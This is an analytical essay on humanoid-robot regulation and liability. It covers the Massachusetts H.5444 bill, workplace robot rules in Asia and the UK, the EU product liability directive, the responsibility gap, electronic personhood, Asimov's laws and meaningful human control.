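In mid-2026, Massachusetts had the most advanced pending state bill on the misuse of robots. Bill H.5444, often called the Responsible Robotics Act, would forbid making, selling or using a robot equipped with a weapon. It would also forbid using a robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain somebody. In an analysis republished by Mondaq (2026), the law firm Mintz explains that offenders would face criminal penalties, and that victims could sue for damages or ask a court to stop the conduct.

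The bill would restrict companies and private users more than the state. Police could use robots in defined circumstances, such as bomb disposal or an emergency with an imminent threat. They would need a warrant where constitutional protections apply and would have to report regularly on their use of robots. The bill would exempt federal defence work, the state's National Guard and defence contractors working under federal contracts. The attorney general could grant waivers for research and education.

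Mintz notes that people in the United States have already mounted machine guns on robot dogs and sold robots fitted with flamethrowers. In 2022 several makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, promised in an open letter not to weaponise their robots. Unlike a criminal ban, this promise does not bind the makers' customers.

Boston Dynamics and two industry groups testified for the Senate version, S.1208, in July 2025. The Robot Report quotes testimony that the bill would clearly indicate what is allowed. Clear limits protect the public, but they also suit a manufacturer that wants customers to trust its machines. This bill suits manufacturers especially well because most of its restrictions apply to people who misuse robots and don't affect ordinary robot design.

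The ban on restraint could cause problems in care homes. A robot turning a confused resident may need to hold her arm so that she doesn't roll off the bed. Whether this counts as restraint would depend on the final wording and the purpose of the hold. A blanket ban might prevent useful care, but a broad medical exception might let a home use robots to keep residents in their rooms.

By June 2026 the House had passed the bill by 155 votes to 1, and it was before the Senate's budget committee. Formal sittings were due to end on 31 July. Mintz had suggested that supporters could pass the bill on its own or attach it to an economic development bill. As of early December, there appears to have been no announcement that the Senate had passed the bill or the governor had signed it, so there is no basis for treating H.5444 as law. The legislature can still pass it at an informal sitting, but a single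 member can block it there, and it will lapse if it is unfinished when a new legislature meets in January 2027.

Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously approved a similar bill, AB 2681, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because he thought it would restrict beneficial police uses too much. The Massachusetts exceptions for police partly address that objection, but they leave the government with robots that citizens may not own.

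Even if H.5444 passed, it would not cover the most common danger from strong humanoids, which is accidents such as a robot falling on a worker or punching in the wrong direction after a software fault. In these cases the robot is unarmed and nobody is using it to threaten anyone. The bill does not require a stop button, a safe distance or a limit on force.

### Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom

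Japan's main binding rules on robot safety cover industrial robots in the workplace. An employer must put up a fence or take other protective measures where a moving robot could endanger workers. Since a clarification in 2013, people have been able to work beside a robot without a fence if a risk assessment shows no remaining danger or the robot meets the relevant international standards. Workers who program or inspect a powered robot within its reach need special training. The employer must also make sure that these workers, or a colleague watching them, can stop the robot immediately if something goes wrong.

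Japan defines an industrial robot mainly as a mechanical arm that moves automatically using stored information. A factory humanoid seems to fit, although the rules were plainly written for fixed arms. An instruction to stop immediately leaves unclear whether a walking robot should cut its power or keep balancing. Japan also has a voluntary national version of ISO 13482 for robots that care for people. Makers and importers of consumer products must report serious accidents to the government within ten days of learning of them, so the government should at least find out if a home humanoid badly injures someone.

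South Korea's workplace rules similarly require fences or sensors around industrial robots, except for robots that meet recognised safety standards. Workers programming a robot within its reach, or the people watching them, must stop the robot at once if they notice a fault.

Since late 2023, Korea has also allowed mobile robots to use pavements as pedestrians. Each robot must pass a safety certification, weigh no more than 500 kg and travel no faster than 15 km/h, and its operator must carry insurance. The government designed this scheme mainly for delivery robots, so the tests provide little information about how a two-legged machine behaves after someone bumps into it.

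South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to provide human management and supervision for "high-impact" AI, which covers listed areas such as medical devices and transport. A humanoid that carries boxes would not fall into this category just because it is strong, but it might if it also counted as a medical device. The Act does not specify whether the supervisor must be able to stop the system or only review its records.

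The United Kingdom has no statute on humanoids either. In Great Britain, the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 still follow the old EU machinery directive, so a maker must assess the machine and normally provide an emergency stop. Separately, the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require employers to ensure that, where appropriate, work equipment has an accessible control that brings it safely to a stop, as well as an emergency stop.

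British employers must also protect the public from risks created by their work, as far as is reasonably practicable. A museum that let a humanoid kick near an unfenced audience could therefore break existing law even if no employee was in danger. A family using its own robot at home has no employer with these duties, so it depends on product safety law. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers update that law, including by recognising new EU requirements, without a new Act of Parliament each time.

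### Which measures let a person stop the machine?

The table compares the main measures that have specific content or a published outline. It leaves out the Shanghai guidelines, which are broad principles, and China's standards framework, which is a plan for later documents. A dash means the measure does not specifically address the subject, although other laws may.

| Measure | Legal force | Weapons | Data | National origin | Emotional dependence | Physical safety | Power to stop |
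|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: research-ethics guidelines | Guidance | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China: planned ethics standard | None yet | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Emotional mode only |
| China: eight other planned standards | None yet | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Not yet known |
| US: workplace and consumer safety law | Binding | – | – | – | – | Yes | No general rule |
| US: American Security Robotics Act | Bill | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
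| Massachusetts: H.5444 | Bill | Yes | – | – | – | Misuse only | – |
| Japan: workplace robot rules | Binding | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea: workplace robot rules | Binding | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Binding | – | – | – | – | Partly | Supervision only |
| Great Britain: machinery and work-equipment rules | Binding | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |

Four of the ten explicitly provide for a person to stop the whole machine. Of these, only China's research-ethics guidelines address today's autonomous robots, and they are not binding product rules. The other three are binding but come from general machinery or workplace law. The Japanese and Korean provisions apply mainly to people working within a robot's reach, so they would not give a stop button to a visitor or someone at home.

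This count can't show how well each measure works. A ban on armed robots may prevent a death without a stop requirement, and a stop requirement does little if nobody enforces it. But the new proposals mostly address subjects that are easy to describe to the public, such as guns, Chinese suppliers and romantic attachment. The technical question of how a balancing robot should stop gets much less attention.

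### Dedicated rules or general law?

Supporters of early rules argue that general law often reacts only after someone is hurt. In a fact sheet for an earlier version of the Massachusetts bill, the ACLU of Massachusetts (2024), a civil liberties group, called for basic safeguards because advanced robots were becoming more accessible and mobile. The injuries at China's robot shows support this argument, since the operators had no common standard for how far back to keep the audience.

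Early rules can also be cheaper to follow. Before production begins, a designer can add a protected stop circuit, an identity code or enough reserve power for the robot to kneel. Fitting these to 100,000 robots already in use would be much harder. Companies also want common requirements so they don't have to design for a different set in each market, but ECNS reports that no dominant international standards for humanoids have emerged.

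The case for general law is that it already covers many of the hazards without defining a humanoid. British employers have to control a dangerous machine whatever its shape. A law limited to robots with a head and two arms would not cover a four-legged machine of the same weight, and companies could redesign their products to avoid the law. Early rules may also reflect the most prominent fear of the time, or favour the large manufacturers that help to write them.

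Yang Qingfeng, a scholar who spoke to Xinmin Weekly, objects to treating humanoids purely as tools. He would fix some basic values firmly in them but leave them room to learn without supervision. His approach would preserve useful abilities that lawmakers can't foresee, but it is hard to reconcile with a duty to keep a robot within a defined task.

The case for relying on general law instead of new rules is stronger in workplaces, where an employer controls the site and an inspector can visit. It is weaker in homes, and in countries where workplace law doesn't protect spectators. New rules are therefore easiest to justify when they are narrow and fill these gaps. A rule for public performances could require a barrier, a trained operator and a tested way to stop any robot strong enough to injure someone. A rule for home robots could require independent testing of how they stop and fall, and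 neither rule would need to define "humanoid".

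## Does making someone pay for harm keep the machine under control?

Most safety rules set out what companies must do before anyone gets hurt. Liability law decides who pays afterwards, but it can also prevent accidents, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them. Lawmakers can make the manufacturer of a two-legged robot pay when a bad stop hurts somebody, and leave the question of how the robot should stop to people who understand the engineering. This works only if the company can afford the damages and victims can prove their claims.

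### Companies with too little to lose

Suppose a company rents out humanoids for shows. Each year there is a 1% chance that one of them will cause an injury costing €10 million, for instance to a child who then needs care for life. Better sensors would cost €30,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from €100,000 a year to €50,000, so the sensors are worth buying.

But if the company has only €2 million, it can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders. The sensors would cost €30,000 and reduce its own expected loss by only €10,000, from €20,000 to €10,000, so it doesn't buy them.

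Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay all it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem*, by the economist Shavell (1986), models how this affects the care people and firms take. In the example, the sensors pay for themselves only if the company has more than €6 million, since 0.5% of €6 million is €30,000.

A judgment-proof company may also run a business that does more harm than good. If the shows earn €50,000 a year before accidents, the owner still expects a profit of €30,000. But the full expected harm is €100,000, so the shows leave society as a whole €50,000 worse off.

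Owners can deliberately keep little money at risk. In a New York case from 1966, a taxi owner had spread his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that the facts an injured pedestrian first pleaded were not enough to make the owner personally liable. A robot-hire business could split up its robots the same way. Many such businesses may be small anyway, since a humanoid for shows can now cost less than a used car.

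### Compulsory insurance and its missing data

One remedy is to let a company operate only if it has enough money or insurance to pay for the harm it might cause. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) examines both options. An insurer covering the full €10 million would have to charge the show company at least €100,000 a year without the sensors and €50,000 with them, plus its own costs. The company would buy the sensors because they would cost €30,000 and save it €50,000.

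This depends on the insurer knowing whether the company has taken the precaution. As Shavell points out, compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care if insurers can't observe it. The premium is then the same with or without the sensors, and the company loses even the €10,000 incentive it had before. The injured child would receive the money, but the injury would be no less likely. An insurer can easily inspect a sensor or a barrier, but it is harder to check how closely an operator watches the robot or how well the maker tested last week's update.

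Insurers also need to know how much each precaution reduces risk, and for humanoids they mostly don't know. If sensors cut a company's yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, an insurer would need about 4,700 company-years of records with sensors, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. There is no public register of injuries, so early premiums will rest largely on guesswork. If insurers charge every company the same, careful companies will subsidise careless ones, and premiums set too high may drive out small companies whose robots do more good than harm.

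Chinese insurers have started selling cover anyway. According to eHangzhou's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025), China Pacific Property Insurance launched the country's first dedicated policy for the commercial use of humanoids in September 2025. It covers production, sales, leasing and use. Such policies should gradually produce the missing data, although insurers may keep it to themselves.

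Car owners' liability and compulsory insurance offer a model for humanoids. In Germany, the holder of a vehicle is liable for traffic accidents regardless of fault and must carry insurance. As the University of Würzburg explains, the injured person therefore always has a solvent party to claim from, and German legal scholars have debated a similar scheme for all highly autonomous machines. But car accidents are mostly independent of one another, which lets insurers predict the yearly total. Anders Sandberg, in Robohub's *Law-abiding robots?* (2016), noted that insurers were already worried about correlated risks from autonomous cars. The same worry applies to humanoids, because one faulty update could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

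### Three ways to claim for one injury

Suppose a lorry driver is making a delivery to the Rotterdam warehouse when the humanoid there turns with a box and breaks his arm. He could have three kinds of claim, depending on the country.

| Type of claim | Who pays | What the driver must prove | When he gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless, such as the warehouse | Carelessness, injury and a causal link | Everyone took reasonable care |
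| Strict liability of the user | The warehouse | Injury and that the robot caused it | No such rule covers the robot |
| Product liability | The maker, and often the importer | A defect, injury and a causal link | The robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect |

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault. France applies it generally to whoever has custody of an object, while Germany applies it to specific risks such as vehicles. Product liability is also strict because careful manufacturing is no defence, but the person harmed must still show that the product was defective.

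Strict liability makes it easiest for the driver to get compensation, but it doesn't always produce the most care. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable precautions owes nothing. If courts treated missing sensors as negligent, buying them would remove the show company's whole expected liability, instead of half of it as under strict liability. Any company with more than €3 million would then have reason to buy the sensors, since 1% of €3 million is the €30,000 they cost, compared with a threshold of €6 million under strict liability. The company with €2 million would skip them under either rule.

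Another advantage of strict liability is that a warehouse liable for every injury has a reason to run its robots when no visitors are in the loading bay. Under a negligence rule, a court is more likely to ask how safely the warehouse ran the robot than whether it should have been running at that hour. The court must also decide what reasonable care is, and there are few accepted standards for humanoids to guide it. No court appears to have published a judgment on who must pay for an injury caused by a humanoid, and the Figure AI suit is unlikely to produce one.

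### Software and learning under the new EU rules

In the EU, a claim against the maker will depend on the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older robots stay under the 1985 rules.

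The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. If another company supplied the AI model that made the robot turn, the driver could claim from that company as well as from the robot's maker. A digital service that the robot needs to work counts as a component if the maker controls it. Internet access doesn't count, but a robot that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection can be defective.

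Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The maker has that control as long as it can supply updates. Courts must also consider how a robot's ability to keep learning affects its safety. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council state that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

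That principle conflicts with a defence the directive keeps. A maker isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. The maker of the Rotterdam robot might argue that no test could have predicted the movement it learned. The driver could reply that the defect was the design, which let the robot learn dangerous movements near people, and that engineers already knew this was possible. His argument seems closer to the purpose of the law, but the defence is in a binding article, while the statement about unexpected behaviour is only in the preamble. Member states may remove the defence for certain types of product, and learning robots would be a sensible choice.

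The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once the driver has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must presume a defect if the maker refuses, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the driver need only show that a defect was likely, without explaining how the neural network works. The maker can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

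This partly fills the gap in machinery law, which gives an injured worker no right to see the robot's log. Germany has gone further than the directive requires. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as software suppliers and the authorities that monitor product safety. But if a third party refuses, the court doesn't presume a defect.

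A hacker's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability if a security flaw made the robot defective. However, a victim who negligently failed to install an update may receive less compensation. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, but a substantial modification, including one caused by continuous learning, can start a new ten-year period.

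The directive bans any cap on what a maker owes, but it doesn't require makers to carry insurance. A maker with €2 million can therefore owe €10 million but pay only €2 million. If the maker is outside the EU, the driver can also claim from the importer, which may have more money. Member states may set up a fund for victims of insolvent companies but don't have to.

Each country must also write the directive into its own law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June 2026. Germany followed in October, while Ireland had not even published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country is late, a victim generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products too.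 The Commission's final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The new rules help with claims against makers, but the known injuries at robot shows mostly involved careless operators. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions.

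The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The formal notice appeared that October in the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). Technology companies had pushed for simpler rules, and Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

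There was a reasonable case for trying the product directive first. But if the Rotterdam driver sues the warehouse for letting him walk through the robot's working area, he must rely on ordinary Dutch law, without the new presumptions. He may therefore prefer to sue the maker, even if the warehouse was more to blame.

### When a person and software share control

Legal scholarship on Chinese accident law identifies three features of humanoids that strain existing rules. The first is "body simulation". A robot with a human form works close to people and can win their trust or affection, so accidents may become more frequent and may cause psychological as well as physical harm. The second is artificial intelligence, which adds behaviour that nobody programmed, often built from the work of several suppliers. The third is hybrid control, in which a person and an algorithm move the robot together,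 making it hard to tell whose mistake caused an injury.

Body simulation looks like the smallest of these problems, since courts already deal with psychological harm and the EU directive covers it when medically recognised. Hybrid control is harder. Suppose a cleaning contractor's employee steers a two-legged humanoid around a kitchen from another city, while software places its feet. She tells it to back away from the cooker. The robot slips on a rug, takes a wide step to recover its balance, and knocks down the owner's elderly father.

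If she saw the father and didn't wait for him to pass, this is ordinary negligence, and the contractor would normally have to pay for its employee's mistake. If she had left plenty of room and the software made the robot step much further than it needed to, the robot was probably defective and the maker should pay.

But suppose the video reached her half a second late. At 1 m/s, the robot would already be half a metre from where she saw it. She responded properly to the picture on her screen, and the software responded properly to her command and to the rug, yet together they hurt someone. The best claim is probably that the whole system was defective because it let the robot move that fast when the video was delayed.

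Under the EU directive, the father can recover the full amount from the maker if he shows that a defect contributed to the harm, even if the operator was also careless. The maker can then try to recover a share from the contractor if national law allows it. A user's foreseeable lapse of concentration doesn't necessarily excuse the maker, because courts judge a product's safety partly by how people can be expected to use it. But the product claim fails if the operator alone was at fault.

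The victim's position is simpler if the operator works for the manufacturer, as NEO's experts do, because one company is responsible for both the operator and the software. The victim is worse off if nobody can find the operator. In The Standard's *More than a paw*, the Hong Kong barrister Albert Luk warns that an anonymous operator could control a robot from another country, which would make investigation nearly impossible. Cases involving remote operators may be common. Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026) states, without giving a source, that most humanoids today are remotely operated.

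Blaming the operator personally would achieve little. She has far less than €2 million, so the judgment-proof problem is even worse in her case, and she can't redesign the software. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

The Chinese scholarship proposes a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that stores the person's commands separately from the algorithm's actions. This would help settle the kitchen case, provided the recorder also stored what the operator saw and when.

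It also proposes making the manufacturer mainly liable, because the manufacturer can prevent accidents most cheaply. But the manufacturer would have a defence if a reasonable person in control of the robot couldn't have avoided the accident either. That would be a poor test for falls, because nobody can stop a robot falling by remote control in under a second. The defence could therefore excuse bad balancing software, and the father would then bear the cost himself.

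### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. In his view, it is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could influence it. An engineer who writes every rule of a robot's behaviour can do both. If the robot forms its own rules from experience, neither the engineer nor the user can predict what it will do in a particular situation. It then seems unfair to blame either of them when it injures somebody, and it makes no sense to blame the robot. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

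One reply is that he asks people to foresee too much. A dog owner can't predict which visitor the dog will bite, but knows that dogs bite. Similarly, a maker can know that a learning robot will sometimes do something dangerous without knowing what. People can be held responsible for deciding to sell it anyway, or to sell it without limits on what it can learn. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a gap appears depends on how people choose to design machines and assign duties, and does not follow from the technology itself.

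Sven Nyholm, another philosopher, replied in 2018 that robots usually act as part of a collaboration in which people set the goals, watch the results and can change or stop the machine. Those people, he argued, are responsible roughly as a manager is responsible for a team. This is convincing for a nurse using one robot at a bedside, but less so for a supervisor of thirty robots that have all learned a new movement overnight.

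Under strict liability, a maker pays for harm even if it did nothing wrong, so a legislature can close the compensation gap whenever it chooses. Matthias's argument still applies when many careful people each contributed a little to an accident. The victim may be fully compensated and still feel that nobody has answered for the injury. The philosopher John Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016 and warned that it could lead people to look for scapegoats.

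Chinese scholars have suggested symbolic punishments for the robot itself, such as switching it off in public. This might comfort some victims, but it wouldn't make the next robot safer unless the maker also corrected the software. It could also draw attention away from the people who decided to sell the robot.

### Could the robot itself pay?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they cause. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, explains that Parliament was concerned about gaps in ordinary liability rules when robots learn from their own experience. The proposed status was closer to that of a company than that of a human being. Its aim was to compensate victims, who would be paid from money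 or insurance the robot could hold. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, neither of which depended on the new status.

Robohub reported in 2016 that an earlier draft of the resolution proposed that the greater a robot's autonomy or ability to learn, the lower other parties' responsibility should be. Under that rule, a maker could have reduced its liability by making its robots less predictable.

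In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to legal personhood for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. They argued that the idea overestimated what robots could do and drew too heavily on science fiction. They also argued that giving robots the status of natural persons might give them human rights such as dignity and citizenship. The status of a company or a trust would not work either, they said, because both depend on people to act for them.

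Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had made a more practical objection in 2017. They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, since legal persons, such as companies, needn't be human. But they argued that people would use robots to shield themselves from liability, and that victims would have no effective way to hold the robots to account.

The earlier numbers support them. Suppose the law made each robot solely liable for its own accidents and required it to hold €50,000. A precaution that cut the chance of a €10 million injury from 1% to 0.5% would prevent €50,000 in expected harm but reduce the robot's expected payments by only €250. The maker, however rich, would have almost no financial reason to spend €30,000 on that precaution. The law would have made the electronic person judgment-proof, meaning it would have too little money to pay for the serious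 harm it caused, much like a taxi company with two cabs.

Requiring each robot to carry €10 million of insurance, as supporters of electronic personhood could suggest, would solve the problem. But the law can require the maker or owner to buy the same insurance without creating a new kind of person. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. Its expert group on liability found the idea unnecessary in 2019, and in October 2020 Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

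### Harm that money cannot repair

Even a rich, well-insured company can't compensate someone it has killed. The victim's family can claim, but in many countries the award depends heavily on lost income and the cost of care. A child who dies has no income and needs no further care, so the death may cost a company less than a permanent injury. A company that considered only its expected payments would then put more effort into preventing the injury than the death. Liability law alone won't correct this, so criminal law and safety rules are also needed.

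In very large accidents, the judgment-proof problem affects big companies too. Suppose a bad update makes all 10,000 robots in a fleet fall at once, 1,000 of them hit someone, and the average claim is €500,000, for a total of €500 million. A maker with €200 million could pay 40% of each claim before going bankrupt, and its insurance might not cover the rest. The maker would gain nothing financially from a precaution that reduced the damage to €300 million, because it would lose everything in either case.

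The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024, for AI systems in general. If a company causes a smaller accident in a way that could have led to an uninsurable disaster, a court could add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The company would then have to take the risk of disaster into account while it could still pay. But the court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. It could also act only after a smaller accident, and a fault shared by a whole fleet may cause a disaster without one.

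## What do ethicists mean by human control?

Liability law gives companies a financial reason to prevent accidents, but it does not specify what part a person should play in a robot's decisions. Most ethicists who write about robots now assign moral duties to the people who design, sell and use them, rather than relying on moral rules built into the machine, an idea that science fiction popularised. They ask how much those people must understand and be able to do.

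### Asimov's three laws

The writer Isaac Asimov set out the best-known rules for robots in "Runaround", a short story of 1942:

1. A robot must not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Suppose a care home could install these laws in its lifting robots. A robot comes to turn a woman with dementia, who needs turning every few hours to prevent bedsores, and she tells it to go away. If it turns her anyway, it will frighten her and may bruise her arm. If it leaves, she may develop a sore that takes weeks to heal. The First Law forbids both, because turning her would injure her and leaving would allow harm through inaction.

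A programmer could tell the robot to choose the lesser harm, but would then have to decide how much fear outweighs a given risk of a sore, and how far ahead the robot should look. "Inaction" is even harder to program because it has no natural limit. While the robot turns this woman, it is failing to help a man climbing out of bed next door. The software needs a way to rank these outcomes, and the First Law doesn't provide one.

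The Second Law doesn't help the woman either. It requires a robot to obey her only if doing so would not harm her, so a robot that predicted a sore would override her every time. Human carers generally let an adult who understands the consequences refuse care, even unwisely. If dementia prevents her from understanding them, somebody has to judge what is best for her.

Asimov built many of his stories on such failures. In "Runaround", a robot on a dangerous errand circles the danger at the distance where a casually worded order and its self-protection balance out. In "Little Lost Robot", engineers delete the inaction clause because robots keep destroying themselves to rescue people who are in no real danger from radiation. A robot without that clause could drop a weight above somebody, knowing it could catch the weight, and then decide not to. Asimov later added a law against harming humanity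 as a whole, but one of his robots admits that nobody could work out what that required in practice.

Language models have made written rules more useful because they can interpret a word like "harm" in context. In 2024 Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a system in which a language model chose tasks for a group of robots and checked those tasks against a "robot constitution" partly inspired by Asimov. The model could reject a task that involved a person or a sharp object. As further safeguards, the robots stopped automatically if the force on their joints exceeded a limit, and a person with a physical off-switch kept every active robot in sight.

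### Laws for the people around the robot

In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods proposed three alternative laws. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. A robot must respond to people as their roles require. It must also have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and does not break the other two laws.

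In the care home, the first of these laws applies to the manager, who must decide whether the robot is ready for the night shift. Under the law on roles, a nurse could tell the robot to lift a resident but a visiting child could not, although a sensible designer would let anyone tell it to stop. A robot that froze halfway through a lift and left a startled carer to take over would break the law on handing over control.

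The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, took a similar approach. Experts at a workshop it organised in 2010 wrote five principles that treat robots as tools and products:

- Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
- Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law.
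- Makers should design robots in ways that assure their safety and security.
- Robots should not deceive vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that they are machines.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

China's current proposals for robots to identify themselves and carry a unique code closely resemble the last two EPSRC principles. But the principles don't specify how much control a person needs over a robot that acts by itself. The most detailed answer came from work on national security, which the first principle exempts.

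### Tracking and tracing

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that such weapons are defined by what they do, so they need not look like soldiers or even use AI. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude a person who is present but can't make a real decision, such as an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

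The phrase "meaningful human control" came into wide use before people agreed on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them from going outside to help an injured stranger doesn't meet the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing doesn't meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

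Their first condition, *tracking*, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. When a robot is turning a resident, for example, her pain is a reason to stop. The robot tracks that reason if, across a wide range of circumstances, it would stop whenever she was in pain and continue when she was not.

Good results in familiar conditions do not prove this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. A lifting robot could make a similar mistake. If people in pain usually raised a hand in its training videos, it might learn to stop for a raised hand, and then carry on turning a resident in pain whose arms are paralysed.

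The reasons a machine responds to need not be those of the person giving it orders. A robot that refuses a hurried carer's command to lift someone without a safety belt may be responding to the reasons of its designers or of a legislature. Changing a machine's surroundings can also help keep it under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't cope with cyclists, and a care home could keep lifting robots out of corridors that visitors use.

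The second condition, *tracing*, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others can fairly hold them to account for those effects. The name refers to tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

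One person needs to have both halves of this understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in a position to prevent the mistake, even though everyone means well.

### One night supervisor and thirty robots

Suppose one supervisor in an office watches thirty lifting robots, which take up all her time, as in the earlier example. One robot is turning a man who had a hip operation last week. He groans and goes rigid, but the robot's software doesn't recognise either as a sign of pain. A carer at the bedside would stop at once, but the supervisor is looking at another screen.

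If the man's pain is the reason that matters, tracking fails here. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system, so a robot that misses signs of pain could still satisfy the condition if a person reliably noticed them in time. She can't do that with thirty robots. But if the robots themselves reliably stopped at any sign of distress, tracking could hold however many robots there were.

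Whether tracing fails depends on how the home came to have only one supervisor. If the manager knew what the robots miss and that one person could not watch thirty of them, and accepted that he would have to answer for the result, responsibility traces to him, as it does to the drunk driver. But if he believed a sales brochure, while the maker's engineers knew about the problem and assumed that the home would employ more staff, nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, and tracing fails too. It could also fail if an overnight software update made even a careful manager's knowledge out of date.

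The supervisor has a duty of her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot checks an aircraft before a flight. Designers must make this check practical. The supervisor might need a plain list of what the robots can't detect and the authority to refuse a thirtieth robot.

### Is the idea too vague to test?

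Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as closer to a philosophy than to a theory engineers can apply, and note that the United States has criticised the term as subjective. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in current formulations of the idea so that designers can use it more easily.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon can be under meaningful human control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad. By the same logic, a care home manager who knowingly lets residents' pain go unnoticed to save money could be in control of the home's robots. The robots fail the tracking condition if the residents' reasons are the relevant ones, but may pass if the manager's are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can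 disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that control alone does not make a system good. A regulator would therefore have to specify whose reasons count before testing any system.

Once that is settled, testers could stage lifts in which actors groan, stiffen, speak or raise a hand, and count how often the robot stops. If it stops in all of 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% by the usual statistical standard. At that rate, if the home's robots perform 120 turns a night and residents show distress during one in twenty, the robots would miss a signal about every six nights. Showing with the same confidence that they miss less than one signal a year would take roughly 6,600 trials without a failure.

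An inspector could also test tracing by asking the responsible manager to predict what the robot will do in a dozen situations, then comparing the predictions with what it does. The pass mark in either test would still be a moral choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect it to vary with the setting, and think that a robot in healthcare should respond more readily to distress than one in a shop. Courts already apply standards that are no more precise, such as "reasonable care", but they have had many more cases in which to work out what those standards mean.

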